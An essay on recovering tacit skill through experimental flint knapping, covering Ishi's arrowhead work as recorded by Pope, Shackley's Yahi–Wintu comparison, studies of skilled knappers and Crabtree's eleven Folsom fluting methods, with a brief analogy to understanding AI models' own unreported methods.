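# Recovering unspoken skill by copying it: experimental flint knapping, Ishi, and the know-how of AI models

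## Tacit skill and how stone is flaked

Flint knapping is the shaping of stone by breaking flakes off it in a controlled way. For most of human history people made their durable cutting tools like this, and a few communities kept knapping long after metal tools had replaced stone ones elsewhere. Knappers left behind finished tools and a lot of waste, but hardly any account of how they worked. Experimental knappers try to recover the missing procedures by making the tools again.

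Archaeologists can also learn from makers who lived late enough to be observed. Ishi, a Yahi man, showed his craft to anthropologists in California between 1911 and 1916. Older written descriptions can help too, but they can mislead. The self-taught Idaho knapper Don Crabtree gives an example in *Some Aspects of Pressure Flaking*. Early accounts mentioned people heating glassy rock, and later readers thought they flaked it by dripping cold water on the hot stone. Experiments showed that nobody can control a flake that way. People heated the stone before flaking it, to make it easier to work.

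A misread report is one problem. A deeper one is that a skilled person may be unable to give a correct report at all.

### What a skilled person cannot say

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but does not, or cannot, put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) started from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist, for example, may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride well.

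Polanyi traced the difficulty to attention. A batsman watches the ball while relying on the bat, and if he looks at the bat, he misses the stroke. A skilled person likewise relies on many small muscular acts while attending to their combined result, and is aware of the acts only through that result. Focusing fully on the acts disrupts the performance, so an expert has trouble observing her own method while using it.

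Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when the experimenters questioned them, they picked out the wrong syllables. Polanyi admitted that such studies covered only a narrow range of cases and did not explain how tacit knowledge works. They do show that people can learn to respond to a cue they cannot correctly identify.

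Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to say everything it consists of. Instruction leaves a gap, which the pupil closes by intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi still thought the contents of a skill could be discovered, since motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts after the fact. He even supplied a formula for cycling, though no cyclist rides by working it out: to correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer into the lean along a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α.

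In the 1970s, Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that American groups already had working. The philosophical essay *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts that no scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and that everyone who did succeed had learned something essential through personal contact. For example, an electrical lead at the top of the device had to be short. Builders who copied an existing laser copied its short lead without knowing why the length mattered.

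From cases like this Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, arrived at three kinds of tacit knowledge:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could say but don't. They may be keeping a secret, or it may not occur to them that the listener needs telling.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge lies in the body, as with balancing on a bicycle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge lies in a community. Much of a master baker's work can go to a machine, on this view, but the judgement of how much a loaf may vary and still count as good depends on shared standards.

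Knapping plausibly involves all of these. A maker might never think to mention that he grinds the edge before each blow, which would be relational knowledge. His sense of how hard to strike is somatic, and his community's standard for a well-made point is collective. Collins stresses that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to a learner, so a learner cannot tell from a maker's silence about a step why he left it out. He holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but he sees no way to build step by step from what anyone now knows to an explicit account of collective knowledge.

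Collins suggested that if a robot could ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, that aspect of riding would be "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a fact about the robot changes nothing about what the human rider knows, and that Collins has confused the task with a person's knowledge of the task. The objection seems right, and it also applies to recovering lost skills such as stone flaking. A modern procedure that yields an ancient form shows one way to make it, but doesn't establish that the ancient maker worked that way.

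### Knowledge and know-how in knapping

The French archaeologist Jacques Pelegrin, himself an expert knapper, made a related distinction within the craft. Clark (2012), in *Stoneworkers' Approaches to Replicating Prismatic Blades*, describes it as one between *connaissances* (knowledge) and *savoir-faire* (know-how), and compares it to psychologists' distinction between declarative memory, for things one can state, and procedural memory, for how to perform actions. A knapper needs both knowledge and know-how, and gains both by knapping. Roughly, knowledge covers the forms a knapper aims for and the procedures for reaching them, while know-how covers judging the particular stone in hand and making the gesture it requires.

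Knapping depends heavily on know-how because no two stones are alike and no two blows land quite the same. Pelegrin, in *Réflexions sur le comportement technique*, describes knapping as a chain of practical decisions rather than a recipe of correct gestures in a fixed order, and compares the knapper to a billiards or chess player. In one of his examples, a knapper is striking a series of blades (long, narrow flakes with roughly parallel edges) from a block of stone called a core. One blade has curled out of the stone halfway down and spoiled the surface. The knapper can strike from the opposite end to clear the flaw, which carries little risk but may shorten later blades. He can try to drive off one thick blade from behind the flaw, which will probably fail but saves the core's yield if it works. Or he can recut the surface from the side, or build a fresh guiding ridge on it, and lose some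 of the blades the core would have given.

Pelegrin thought that learners pick up most of the concepts by watching, before they strike a flake. They take longer to develop motor control, an eye for angles and curvature, better prediction of consequences, and sustained care. A blade snaps if the blow is too violent and curls out early if it is too soft. With experience, much of the reasoning becomes "semi-conscious" and habits become hard to change. Pelegrin had learned to make flat, regular handaxes from the prehistorian François Bordes, and he found it mentally uncomfortable to make them in any other shape.

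This account rests largely on Pelegrin's observation of his own knapping, supplemented by neurology, and if Polanyi is right, an expert's introspection is doubtful evidence. But other evidence supports the account. Roux and Bril discuss Kanzi, a bonobo whom researchers tried to teach to make stone tools. Kanzi understood that breaking stones produces flakes with cutting edges, but after a few years of practice he still produced mostly splinters and could not control the fracture. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, one of the researchers who worked with him, attributed this to the mechanics of his body and not to his understanding, which would mean that he had some of the knowledge but lacked the know-how.

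Ethnographers have found the same gap in human crafts. Karlin (1991), in *Connaissances et savoir-faire*, borrows the anthropologist Marie-Noëlle Chamoux's notion of embodied know-how, in which workers know how to do a job but do not completely know how they know. When they describe their work, they tend to leave out the gestures that seem obvious to them.

### How stone breaks

Researchers can learn how a stone tool was made without an explanation from its maker, because the stone fractures according to regular rules. Flint, chert and obsidian (volcanic glass) break *conchoidally*, forming smooth curved surfaces like the inside of a shell.

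When a knapper strikes straight down on a flat stone surface, well in from the edge, the crack spreads through the stone as a complete cone with its tip at the point of impact. Crabtree explains that the same blow produces half a cone at the edge of a rectangular block, where there is stone on only one side, and a quarter of a cone at a corner. A flake is a piece of stone that comes away along part of such a cone. It carries the positive part, including a swelling called the bulb just below the point of impact, while the block keeps the matching hollow, called the scar. Because the angle of the cone is fairly constant, an analyst can work out the direction of the blow from the fracture surface on either piece.

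A knapper mainly controls the *platform*, which is the prepared spot where force is applied, and the angle and amount of that force. The angle steers the crack, and Crabtree used a flatter strike for a thinner piece. The amount of force has to suit the width of the flake and how far the platform stands clear of the stone around it. Crabtree considered it fairly easy to detach a flake. It is harder to control the flake's length, width, thickness and ending. A flake that stops short in a right-angled break leaves a *step fracture*, which the knapper usually has to clear away. But on some arrow points Crabtree ended flakes in a step or hinge on purpose, so that a flake from the opposite edge would meet the break and thin the piece.

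Knappers apply force in two main ways. In *percussion* they strike the stone, either directly with a hammer or indirectly through a punch. Brittle obsidian shatters under a hard hammerstone, so Crabtree recommends a softer stone such as sandstone or limestone, and keeps granite and quartzite for tougher flint. He switches to an antler rod for thinning because it delivers less shock. In *pressure flaking* knappers press a blunt point of antler, bone or metal against the edge until a flake comes off. Pressure is precise but tiring, so they usually remove the bulk of the stone by percussion first.

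The usual sequence for making a spear point or arrowhead starts with a *blank*, a piece of suitable size whose intended form nobody could yet guess. The knapper shapes it by percussion into a *preform*, an unfinished tool that has its shape but not its final flaking. Between rounds of flaking, the knapper must prepare the edge again. Crabtree pressed it against a smooth stone until it had a bevel of about 45 degrees, then rubbed away the weak, sharp parts so that it would not crumble under the next blow. The knapper finishes the point by pressure flaking. Each stage produces *waste flakes*, which archaeologists call debitage.

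French researchers distinguish the *method*, how a knapper organises the removals, from the *technique*, the physical means of detaching them. An analyst can see the layout of removals directly on an ancient piece. But as the French Ministry of Culture's *How were these objects made?* explains, researchers have to identify the technique by comparing the ancient marks with marks from modern knapping of known technique. Such comparisons have limits. Touze and Rots, working on blades, report that traces can separate harder from softer tools, but that saying more about the tool seems to require residues it left on the stone.

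### Replicate-and-check

Archaeologists generally call this kind of work replication or experimental knapping. Its logic, under the plainer name *replicate-and-check*, has four steps:

1. Propose a procedure: which tool, which platform, which removals in which order.
2. Perform it, on similar stone and with tools the original maker could have had.
3. Compare the product with the original.
4. Compare the *process traces*, meaning whatever the procedure leaves behind besides its product, such as waste flakes, typical errors and wear on the hammers.

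The first modern knappers focused on the product. Olausson (2010), in *The Use and Abuse of Experimental Flintknapping in Archaeology*, recalls that they mostly wanted tricks that gave the desired effect, and that some used tools made of modern materials. Interest in the stages of manufacture came later, and Crabtree and his fellow American Errett Callahan were among its early advocates.

Crabtree's own work shows why the fourth step matters. He copied arrow points of the Hohokam, a prehistoric people of the American Southwest, from a small collection that had no waste flakes. He conceded that he had to infer the early stages and that they might not be the original ones, but added that if the finished piece is a true replica, one may safely assume that the earlier stages matched too. This doesn't follow, because knappers can reach the same result in different ways, as Olausson notes. This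 is called *equifinality*, and Crabtree's celebrated copies of Aztec obsidian blades turned out to be an example of it. Elsewhere in the same typescript, he claims more cautiously that an experiment is more likely to be correct if its debris matches the ancient debris.

Knapping leaves an unusual amount of such debris because it only removes material, and the removed pieces survive. Olausson contrasts this with pottery and bronze casting, where many stages of the work are no longer visible. Archaeologists can sometimes fit the flakes back together, and Karlin explains that this *refitting* restores the order in which they came off. At Verberie, a site in northern France from late in the last Ice Age, refitted cores show sound work at the start and frequent accidents among the last blades. Pelegrin saw careless preparation behind those late failures, and his interpretation was that the knappers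 no longer cared much about the outcome.

If a proposed procedure keeps producing waste that doesn't match the archaeological waste, an archaeologist has good reason to drop it. A match doesn't prove that the procedure was used, because another that nobody has tried yet might produce the same waste.

Experimental knapping began in a mid-nineteenth-century argument about whether the rough flints found with extinct animals were tools. Sceptics held that weather and rolling gravel had shaped them. Gunflint makers were still in business, so archaeologists could study how they worked. Sven Nilsson in Sweden had knapped gunflints since childhood, and John Evans in England studied the gunflint trade before making tools himself with pebbles and antler. *Early Efforts in Experimental Archaeology* reports that Evans demonstrated both percussion and pressure flaking at a congress in Norwich in 1868.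 It also reports that he taught Augustus Pitt-Rivers, who declared that experiment now let archaeologists tell the smallest chip struck by a person from a natural one. Their contemporary Edward Simpson, a forger known as "Flint Jack", worked with a metal hammer and cared only that the result would pass for old.

Like the cyclist, an AI model may perform a task well but describe its own method wrongly. Its computations also leave process traces, so the archaeologists' methods might help recover what the model actually does. This parallel is an inference from comparing the two fields, and does not seem to appear in the research on either.

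## What Ishi and other working knappers showed observers

Ishi was the last survivor of the Yahi, the southernmost group of the Yana people of northern California. Saxton Pope, a surgeon who became Ishi's doctor and friend, tells the story in *Hunting With Ishi* (1974), in chapters first published in 1923. By Pope's account, white settlers' expeditions killed hundreds of Yana a year, until fewer than a dozen remained out of two or three thousand. The survivors hid in the canyon of Deer Creek. In 1908 a power company's survey party came upon them there, and the whites who searched their camp took the bows, arrows, fishing tackle and a fur robe. Ishi's mother and uncle died soon afterwards. In August 1911 a butcher's boy found Ishi alone and half starved in a corral outside Oroville, and an armed party took him to the town jail.

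The anthropologists Alfred Kroeber and Thomas Waterman argued against sending Ishi to a reservation, where he would have lived among old enemies who did not speak his language. According to Taylor, in *Ishi and the D.B. Lyon Connection*, an article on a collectors' website, the Indian Bureau let the University of California take charge of him instead. He lived at its anthropology museum in San Francisco until he died of tuberculosis in March 1916. Selmer (2025) explains in *Ishi Point* that he would not tell strangers his name, so Kroeber called him Ishi, the Yana word for "man".

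Ishi earned a wage as a janitor and helped scholars record his language, songs and stories. On Sundays he sometimes showed visitors how to make stone tools, shoot a bow or weave a fishnet. The local news site Hoodline (2016) quotes a special agent, Kelsey, who estimated that Ishi had raised museum attendance from 30 people a week to more than 3,000 in some weeks. Ishi was free to walk around the city, and when Pope and others took him back to his own country after three years, he did not want to stay. But he had very few other places to go, and the museum profited from his performances. Nearly everything observers wrote about his knapping describes work he did under these conditions.

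### From boulder to arrowhead

The fullest description is by Pope (1918), in *Yahi Archery*, who had spent three years making bows and arrows, shooting and hunting with Ishi. He set out the arrowhead work roughly as follows:

1. Ishi shattered a boulder of obsidian by throwing another rock on it.
2. He held a short piece of deer antler or bone against a projecting part of one of the chunks and struck it a glancing blow with a stone. This is indirect percussion, with the antler as the punch.
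3. He chose one of the resulting flakes by its shape and grain. The best were about three inches long, an inch and a half wide and half an inch thick.
4. He laid a buckskin pad over his left palm, folded his fingers over the flake to hold it there, and rested his left elbow on his left knee. In his right hand he took the flaker, a piece of antler bound to a stick about a foot long. The stick lay under his forearm and gave him leverage.
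5. He pressed the antler against the edge of the obsidian until a small flake came off. After several flakes he turned the piece and worked the opposite edge, and he went on like this until he had a triangle.
6. To cut the notches, he swapped the pad for a leather thumb-piece and held the point on it with his left index finger. Then he pressed a tool the size of a shoemaker's awl towards the ball of his thumb.

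Ishi took about half an hour to make an arrowhead. Pope later wrote that the finished arrowheads were usually two inches long, seven-eighths of an inch wide and an eighth of an inch thick, with larger ones for war and smaller ones for hunting bear.

Ishi complained that knapping cramped his hands, and close work often gave him a headache. He told Pope that the men of his people used to make arrowheads away from camp, sitting in a circle in the sun with black mud on their faces to keep the chips out of their eyes. They worked in silence, so they did not explain the work to one another as they did it. Pope did not know whether the silence was ceremonial or meant to keep splinters out of their mouths.

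Pope's plates also show a flake as struck, a point taking shape, one nearly done, a finished one, and some of the tiny chips that came off along the way. A later knapper can compare their own work at these stages with the examples, though the plates show only a small, selected sample.

### What the description leaves out

Pope recorded the tools and their sizes, Ishi's posture and the order of the work, but not how hard Ishi pressed, beyond writing that he did it "with vigor". He also wrote that Ishi took off long, deep chips or light finishing flakes "as the condition required", a phrase that covers most of the chain of decisions Pelegrin described.

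Pope did not mention preparing the edge either. *California Knapping* (Campbell, 1999) retells Pope's description and adds advice from Campbell's own practice. Campbell presses straight into the edge, then slowly shifts the pressure downward, and the flake comes away as the force reaches the lower face. If he keeps pushing straight in, the edge crumbles, and if he only pushes down, he gets a nick. He also rubs the edge lightly with sandstone and leaves the grit on, which helps the antler grip. Ishi may well have done all this without Pope noticing, or he may have managed some other way.

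Pope wrote down many of Ishi's explanations, but he gives none for why Ishi pressed the stone in one place and not another. Ishi told him that a bow must lie flat because one left standing sweats and grows weak, and that arrows should be red and green because those colours make them fly straight. Pope admitted to "imperfect language communication" when he tried to get the details of a bear hunt, although he later picked up a fair amount of Yana.

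Ishi's explanations might not have been correct anyway. He fixed his arrowheads so that the blade stood upright when he drew the bow, because he thought it would then slip more easily between an animal's ribs. Pope pointed out that an arrow spins in flight, so the blade doesn't stay upright. The old English archers lined up their broadheads for the same mistaken reason. Both kinds of arrow worked, but a student who relied on the makers' explanations would have learned something false about why they worked.

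Other observers in California noticed things that Pope missed. Campbell quotes Paul Schumacher, who in 1877 described a Yurok arrow maker near the mouth of the Klamath River. Schumacher distinguished three movements of the tool. One removed large flakes to rough out the shape, another drove long flakes to the middle of the piece and left a ridge there, and the last took small chips off the cutting edge. He also saw that the man worked from the fragile tip towards the stronger base. Schumacher's description comes closer to the knapper's plan than anything Pope wrote about flaking.

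Observers described different grips. Ishi held the edge of the flake parallel to the lines of his wrist, while the Yurok man held it at right angles to them. Western Mono knappers gripped the obsidian between a straight thumb and a bent index finger, sometimes with no pad, and pressed with a small bone from a deer's foot. All of them worked stone by pressure, and it seems unlikely that anyone could tell from a finished arrowhead which grip its maker had used.

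### Did anyone learn to knap from him?

At least one observer, the archaeologist Nels Nelson, tried to copy Ishi's work. Nelson knew Ishi by 1912, the date of his photograph *View of Ishi and his house*, and published the essay *Flint Working by Ishi* in 1916. Whittaker (2015), in *Lithic Bibliography*, reproduces the key passage. Nelson admitted that he had not experimented much and could not say why Ishi proceeded as he did. "He gets results which I cannot imitate, try as I will," he wrote. Ishi's chips were thin and slender and ran at least two-thirds of the way across the face, while Nelson's were short and thick, which made his points clumsy, to Ishi's disgust.

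Nelson had in effect tested himself on a small scale by copying Ishi's work and checking how well he had done. He had watched the procedure, Ishi was there to judge the result, and he compared the waste as well as the points. He could see what was wrong with his chips but couldn't correct it. His failure shows that a trained observer could watch the whole sequence and still be unable to do it. He was only one man with little practice, though, so it doesn't show how long a diligent pupil would have needed.

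Pope was the closest thing Ishi had to an apprentice. He wrote that Ishi taught him to make bows and arrows, to shoot and to hunt. Within about three months he caught up with Ishi in target shooting, but by then he and his colleague J. V. Cooke had moved towards English methods. Pope did not say that he learned to flake stone, and he named nobody who learned to make arrowheads from Ishi. When he went deer hunting with a friend, their arrows had steel heads.

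Scholars already knew about pressure flaking in 1911. John Evans had demonstrated it in 1868, Schumacher had described it on the Klamath in 1877, and the ethnographer Goddard knew an old Hupa man who still practised it. Pope's account rests on three years in Ishi's company, and the only attempt at imitation that anyone wrote up failed. These facts fit poorly with a popular version of the story, in which scholars regained a lost art from Ishi in a few lessons.

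Lessons do seem to help. The American knapper Callahan wrote that students in his workshops learn in one week what took him ten years on his own. That is a teacher's estimate of his own teaching, and controlled experiments with novices test the effect better. Even if he is right, his students have a teacher who shares their language and has set out to teach them, while Nelson was watching Ishi give demonstrations at a museum.

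### The Ishi stick

Later knappers took at least the name, and perhaps the tool itself, of the "Ishi stick" from the record. It is a pressure flaker with a long handle. Selmer explains that the extra leverage lets a knapper use the strength of the body to drive longer flakes with more control. Keffer, in *Instructions for Making Ishi Sticks and/or Pressure Flakers*, makes the tip from a quarter-inch copper rod and the handle from a plastic bar 16 to 20 inches long.

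Ishi's stick had an antler tip, and Pope gave its length as about a foot. Campbell says it was as long as the distance from Ishi's elbow to the tip of his middle finger, which on most men is well over a foot and closer to the length of the modern version. Ishi did not invent the design. Pope illustrated it with a Yurok flaker, which Campbell measures at just over 17 inches, and Campbell also shows a Maidu one of 11½ inches and describes a Hupa one with a 15-inch handle. Knappers have asked how authentic the modern tool is, and *Ishi sticks, Iceman picks and good-for-nothing things* (Callahan and Wescott 1999) addresses that question.

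The name is also a little odd, because at the museum Ishi mostly used a different tool.

### Iron, glass and an audience

Pope wrote in 1918 that Ishi soon took up modern tools. He replaced his obsidian blade and sandstone scraper with a jackknife and a file, and went back to the older methods only when someone asked to see them. He kept deer antler for heavier flaking but mostly used a soft iron rod, eight inches long and three-sixteenths of an inch thick, with cloth wrapped around most of it as a handle. His notching tool was a wire nail set in wood. Pope explained that tempered steel is too hard for a flaker, because the tip has to dent slightly so that the sharp edge of the obsidian catches in it.

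So the step-by-step account with the antler flaker is at least partly a re-enactment. Ishi had used such methods and was very good at flaking, so there is no reason to think he made the procedure up. But he probably made many of the museum points with iron, so they are a poor guide to what antler does to obsidian. Schumacher reported that Klamath knappers had also begun to use iron, and that the rock did not work as well with it and turned brittle where the edge should be sharp. Because the tool may make a difference, anyone comparing Ishi's chips with ancient ones needs to know which tool he used.

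When Pope described the same work again in 1923, he left out the iron rod. In this version, Ishi flaked only with antler and cut the notches with a small piece of bone. He also began by throwing one chunk of obsidian against another, without an antler punch. Pope may have been simplifying for general readers, and he referred them to his earlier paper for the details. But someone who read only the 1923 version would take an occasional demonstration for Ishi's everyday practice. Campbell's retelling also includes the bone notching tool.

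The 1923 chapters also called Ishi "absolutely untouched by civilization" and said that he had no name for iron. Pope's 1918 paper contains the evidence against this:

- One of the old Yahi arrows in the museum has a head of window glass, and there is blood on the arrow.
- The blue paint on the arrows from Ishi's hut was an American pigment.
- Ishi remembered a man in his tribe who owned an iron axe and a long knife.
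- The caption to the Yurok flaker describes it as the type the Yahi used "before iron was known", which implies that they had changed to iron at some point.

Taylor also reports that in 1889 a young hunter, Darwin Lyon, ran into a party of Yahi and picked up an arrow-making kit they had dropped, which held several pieces of unworked glass. So Ishi's people were already working with the settlers' materials while hiding from the settlers, and the iron rod he used at the museum may not have been new to him. KRCB, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that the California Indian Museum and Cultural Center calls it a mistake to label Ishi "wild" or the "last of a Stone Age tribe".

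Ishi's audience affected what he made. He produced many long, narrow points of plate glass, which Pope described as show pieces, too fragile to use. He made others from beer and medicine bottles, and gave points away to visitors and friends. Taylor thought the three points Ishi gave to Lyon, whom he met in 1915, were finer than those he gave to Kroeber, Waterman or Pope. A museum collection of such points over-represents his most spectacular work. The few glass points on the arrows stolen from his camp in 1908 are better evidence of his ordinary work.

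Observers in Australia have met the same problem. Whittaker summarises several studies by Kim Akerman, who worked with stoneworkers in the Kimberley region. These stoneworkers also came to prefer glass for their pressure-flaked points, and probably made many of the large, fine ones for exchange and for tourists. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, other men sold stone blades as knives and spears, but mostly mounted old rejects they had picked up at the quarries. Akerman warned that some accounts of "traditional" knapping are wrong because the men observed remembered it poorly or had never been very skilled. He had heard Aboriginal people explain that their ancestors made Kimberley points by heating a flake and carefully dripping water on it. Crabtree's experiments ruled out this procedure, so people who have inherited a tradition may fill its gaps by guessing, as archaeologists do.

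Nobody can say that Ishi lacked skill, because the points survive. It is less clear whose skill it was.

### Yahi or Wintu?

Pope called his paper *Yahi Archery* and assumed that Ishi worked as the Yahi did. Nobody had properly analysed the points, cores, waste and tools that Ishi left at the museum when the archaeologist M. Steven Shackley began measuring them in 1990. Shackley published his conclusions in *The Stone Tool Technology of Ishi and the Yana of North Central California* (2000).

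Shackley first compared Ishi's points with those from Kingsley Cave and Paynes Cave, where the Yahi and southern Yana had lived into historic times, and found that they looked very different. Almost all the points Ishi made at the museum took one of two triangular forms. One had side notches, a concave base and a relatively large blade. The other had corner notches and a stem that widened towards a mostly straight base. The notches were typically keyhole-shaped. The two caves had hardly any points like these, and the one side-notched example from Kingsley Cave may have come by trade, because it was made of a brown chert that does not occur in the area.

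Shackley then turned to points from the Redbank site, a historic village of the Wintu, who were neighbours of the Yahi and spoke an unrelated language. Some were nearly identical to Ishi's. A discriminant analysis, which uses several measurements at once to see which known group an object most resembles, supported this impression. He concluded that a male relative from the Wintu or another neighbouring people had probably taught Ishi to make arrowheads. This is also plausible because very few Yahi were left, and the oral history of the neighbouring Maidu describes intermarriage and the Yahi carrying off women and children.

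Shackley used an arrow from the 1908 camp to argue that Ishi hadn't simply invented forms that pleased museum visitors. An X-ray through the arrow's binding showed a glass point of the same corner-notched form that Ishi made at the museum. This is good evidence, but it is a single arrow, and nobody seems to have asked Ishi whether he made it. Because the point is corner-notched, it also can't show that Ishi made the side-notched form, which is the closest match with Redbank, before 1911.

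Ishi could also copy things he had not grown up making. In 1914 someone showed him the design of curved obsidian objects from around Stockton, well south of Yahi country, and he easily made several. A knapper that versatile might have learned the Wintu style from traded points, without a Wintu teacher. The Wintu side of the comparison also depends on one site, which is strictly in the territory of the Nomlaki, a closely related group. Shackley accepted that nobody will ever know who taught Ishi, or whether he learned among the Yahi or as a boy somewhere else.

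Selmer also mentions that long-handled flakers like the one in Ishi's toolkit are more common at historic Wintu sites than at Yahi and Yana ones. If that holds up, it would be useful evidence about how he worked, not just the shape he was aiming for. On balance, Shackley's comparison makes it doubtful that Ishi's points were typically Yahi and makes a Wintu connection likely, but it does not show that the steps Pope wrote down were Wintu steps.

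### Measuring living experts

Ishi's observers had notebooks and cameras, and most of them saw only one knapper. Later researchers have compared experts with less skilled people in communities where the craft was still practised, and have measured some of what Pope could only describe as vigour.

Dietrich Stout watched experienced makers and apprentices at work in Langda, a village in the highlands of Indonesian New Guinea where men made stone heads for adzes. An apprenticeship there could last five years or more. Stout compared the adze heads and waste flakes the two groups produced. *Skill and Cognition in Stone Tool Production* (2002) reports that the experienced men made longer heads that were slimmer in proportion.

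Unlike the silent circle that Ishi remembered, the men at Langda worked together using a technical vocabulary and commented on one another's work. An experienced man might help an apprentice with a difficult piece. They therefore shared much of their knowledge openly. Apprentices still needed years of practice, which suggests that a lack of expert advice was not their main obstacle.

In *Skills and Learning Difficulties Involved in Stone Knapping* (1995), Valentine Roux, Blandine Bril and Gilles Dietrich studied the blow itself more closely, working with bead makers in Khambhat, western India, who shape carnelian and similar stones. A knapper there sits with an iron spike fixed in the ground, holds the stone against its tip, and taps the stone with a light hammer with a buffalo-horn head. The flake comes off where the stone meets the spike. Some workshops made high-quality beads, and their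 craftsmen trained for many years. Others made cheaper beads, and their craftsmen trained for a much shorter time. The researchers could therefore compare two groups that used the same tools and technique but differed in skill.

The researchers fixed an accelerometer to the hammer to record how sharply it sped up and slowed down with each blow. They asked craftsmen from both groups to make beads from carnelian and from glass, which was unfamiliar to the craftsmen and breaks more easily. Both groups knew how to go about shaping a bead, but they differed most in how well they controlled each blow. The more skilled men were much better at adjusting the hammer's acceleration to suit the glass.

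A craftsman would have trouble describing that adjustment, and an observer could easily miss it because the posture, tools and order of work all look the same. Pope's record of Ishi lacks this kind of information. Testing the men on glass as well as carnelian makes the result more convincing, since none of them had a practised routine for glass. The measurements don't show whether the better knappers were responding to the sound of the last blow, its feel in the hand, the look of the scar, or something else.

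## Crabtree's eleven ways of making a Folsom point

The people who made Folsom points lived more than ten thousand years ago, and nobody handed down their craft. Don Crabtree spent decades trying to work out how they did it. In *A Stoneworker's Approach to Analyzing and Replicating the Lindenmeier Folsom*, Crabtree (1966) describes eleven methods he tried, explains why he gave most of them up, and admits that he could not choose between the last two.

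### A thin point with a groove down each face

Hunters on the North American grasslands tipped spears or darts with Folsom points, mostly to kill a kind of bison that is now extinct. *Why Flute?* (Ahler and Geib, 2000) dates the points to between about 10,900 and 10,200 radiocarbon years ago. George McJunkin, a Black cowboy and ranch foreman, found the first ones near Folsom, New Mexico, in 1908, inside the rib cage of a giant bison. He could not interest scientists in them, and none came to look until 1926, after his death, according to the University of Texas' *Researchers try to replicate tool making techniques of prehistoric Americans* (1999). The find then showed that people had reached the Americas thousands of years earlier than most scholars had believed.

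Crabtree concentrated on the finest points from Lindenmeier, a site in Colorado. They are up to 2½ inches long and average about three-quarters of an inch wide. He counted 152 tiny scars around the edge of one point, left by a tool whose tip can't have been more than a millimetre across. But knappers were mainly interested in the flute, a broad, shallow groove that runs from the base to the tip on each face. The maker made each flute by removing a single long flake, called the channel flake. On the point Crabtree measured, the stone between the two flutes is only 5/64 of an inch thick, or about two millimetres.

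A channel flake is almost as large as the point it comes from. To remove it, the knapper has to send a crack just under the surface along the whole length of a thin piece of stone, and bring it out at the tip without breaking the tip off. The piece is so light that it tends to move with a blow instead of resisting it. The knapper then has to do the same on the other face, where the piece is thinner and needs a new platform because the first flake removed the old one. The new platform sits lower, between two projecting corners called tangs, with hardly any room for a tool. Crabtree could make a common side-notched point in five to ten minutes, but a Folsom point could take several hours of preparation, and a mistake in the fluting could still ruin it.

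### From a tourist's description to the Denver preforms

Around 1928 a tourist from Colorado told Crabtree about an odd point with "blood grooves" on both faces. The tourist thought someone had ground the grooves to make the animal bleed. Several years later Crabtree got a Folsom point and spent the next ten years trying to copy it, with little success. By his own account, he filled his files with "broken and misshapen projectiles".

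Crabtree made more progress once he could study other specimens. In 1941 he went to Washington, where the archaeologist Frank Roberts had a collection of Folsom points and channel flakes from Lindenmeier. Knudson (1982), in *Don E. Crabtree, 1912-1980*, writes that Roberts had called Crabtree in as a consultant. Crabtree recalled that the visit was brief but greatly helped him understand the technology.

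In 1963 the archaeologist Marie Wormington let Crabtree examine the Folsom material at the Denver Museum of Natural History, which included some preforms. For the first time he could see how the makers had prepared a point for fluting. They had polished the tip and left it thicker than a finished point required.

Crabtree reasoned that neither feature would help a knapper who held the preform in the hand, and that the extra stone might even get in the way. Both made sense if the maker rested the tip on something solid while applying force at the other end, because a thick, polished tip could withstand the strain. Until then, Crabtree had kept the tip clear of anything solid because he expected contact to crush the channel flake.

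He now put a preform in a clamp and rested its tip on the edge of an antler block, placed so the flake would clear the block as it came off. He snapped fewer tips, and the flakes had the same characteristics as the ancient ones. He described his idea to another Idaho knapper, Gene Titmus, who also got better results with it.

This is a good inference. The preforms led Crabtree to try something he had expected to fail, and it worked. He could hardly have got the idea from finished points, because a maker would retouch the tip after fluting. Titmus's results also make it less likely that the improvement was peculiar to Crabtree. But Titmus knew what Crabtree hoped to see, the two went on to develop the method together, and Crabtree gave no success counts for either of them.

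The preforms are also better evidence for the anvil than for the clamp. A thick, polished tip suggests where the tip rested, but not what held the edges. Crabtree inferred the clamp mainly from his own trouble in keeping such a small piece still. He answered sceptics by saying that anyone who could flute a Folsom point could surely tie two pieces of wood together. That is fair, but it shows only that a clamp was possible. He also ground the edges near the base so that the clamp would not break them. He noted that grinding also keeps the stone from cutting the lashings that hold it to the shaft, so ground edges on an ancient point would not prove that its maker used a clamp.

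### Eleven methods and one standard

Crabtree accepted a method only if the channel flake left a scar with every feature of the scars on the ancient points. On the Lindenmeier points he studied, the base is nearly as thin as a knife edge between the tangs. The flute curves slightly along its length and usually thins to nothing at the tip, without an abrupt break. The table lists his eleven methods and his verdicts.

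| Method | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|
| I. Direct blow, preform held in the hand | Dropped: rippled flake with an abrupt end; thick base; no room for the hammer between the tangs |
| II. Preform fixed in a handle and swung against a stone | Failed so far, but worth more trials: shattered bases, heavy ripples, lost tips |
| III. Direct blow, preform standing on an anvil | Dropped: forces from the two ends meet and shatter the point |
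| IV. Punch and hammer, tip unsupported | Dropped: flake ripples, then stops short or takes off the tip |
| V. Punch and hammer, tip supported | Kept, but only with both clamp and anvil |
| VI. Hand-held pressure, short tool | Dropped: thins the base but cannot carry a flake to the tip |
| VII. Hand-held pressure, long-handled tool | Dropped: more leverage, but the same trouble holding the preform |
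| VIII. Pressure with a short shoulder crutch | Dropped: too little force for a full-sized flute; dangerous if the preform is in the hand |
| IX. Pressure with a chest crutch and clamp, no anvil | Dropped: too many breakages; the flute takes off the tip |
| X. Pressure with a chest crutch, clamp and anvil | Kept: flake runs from base to tip and leaves the right kind of scar |
| XI. As X, with a second person striking the crutch | Barely possible for Folsom; may suit larger fluted points |

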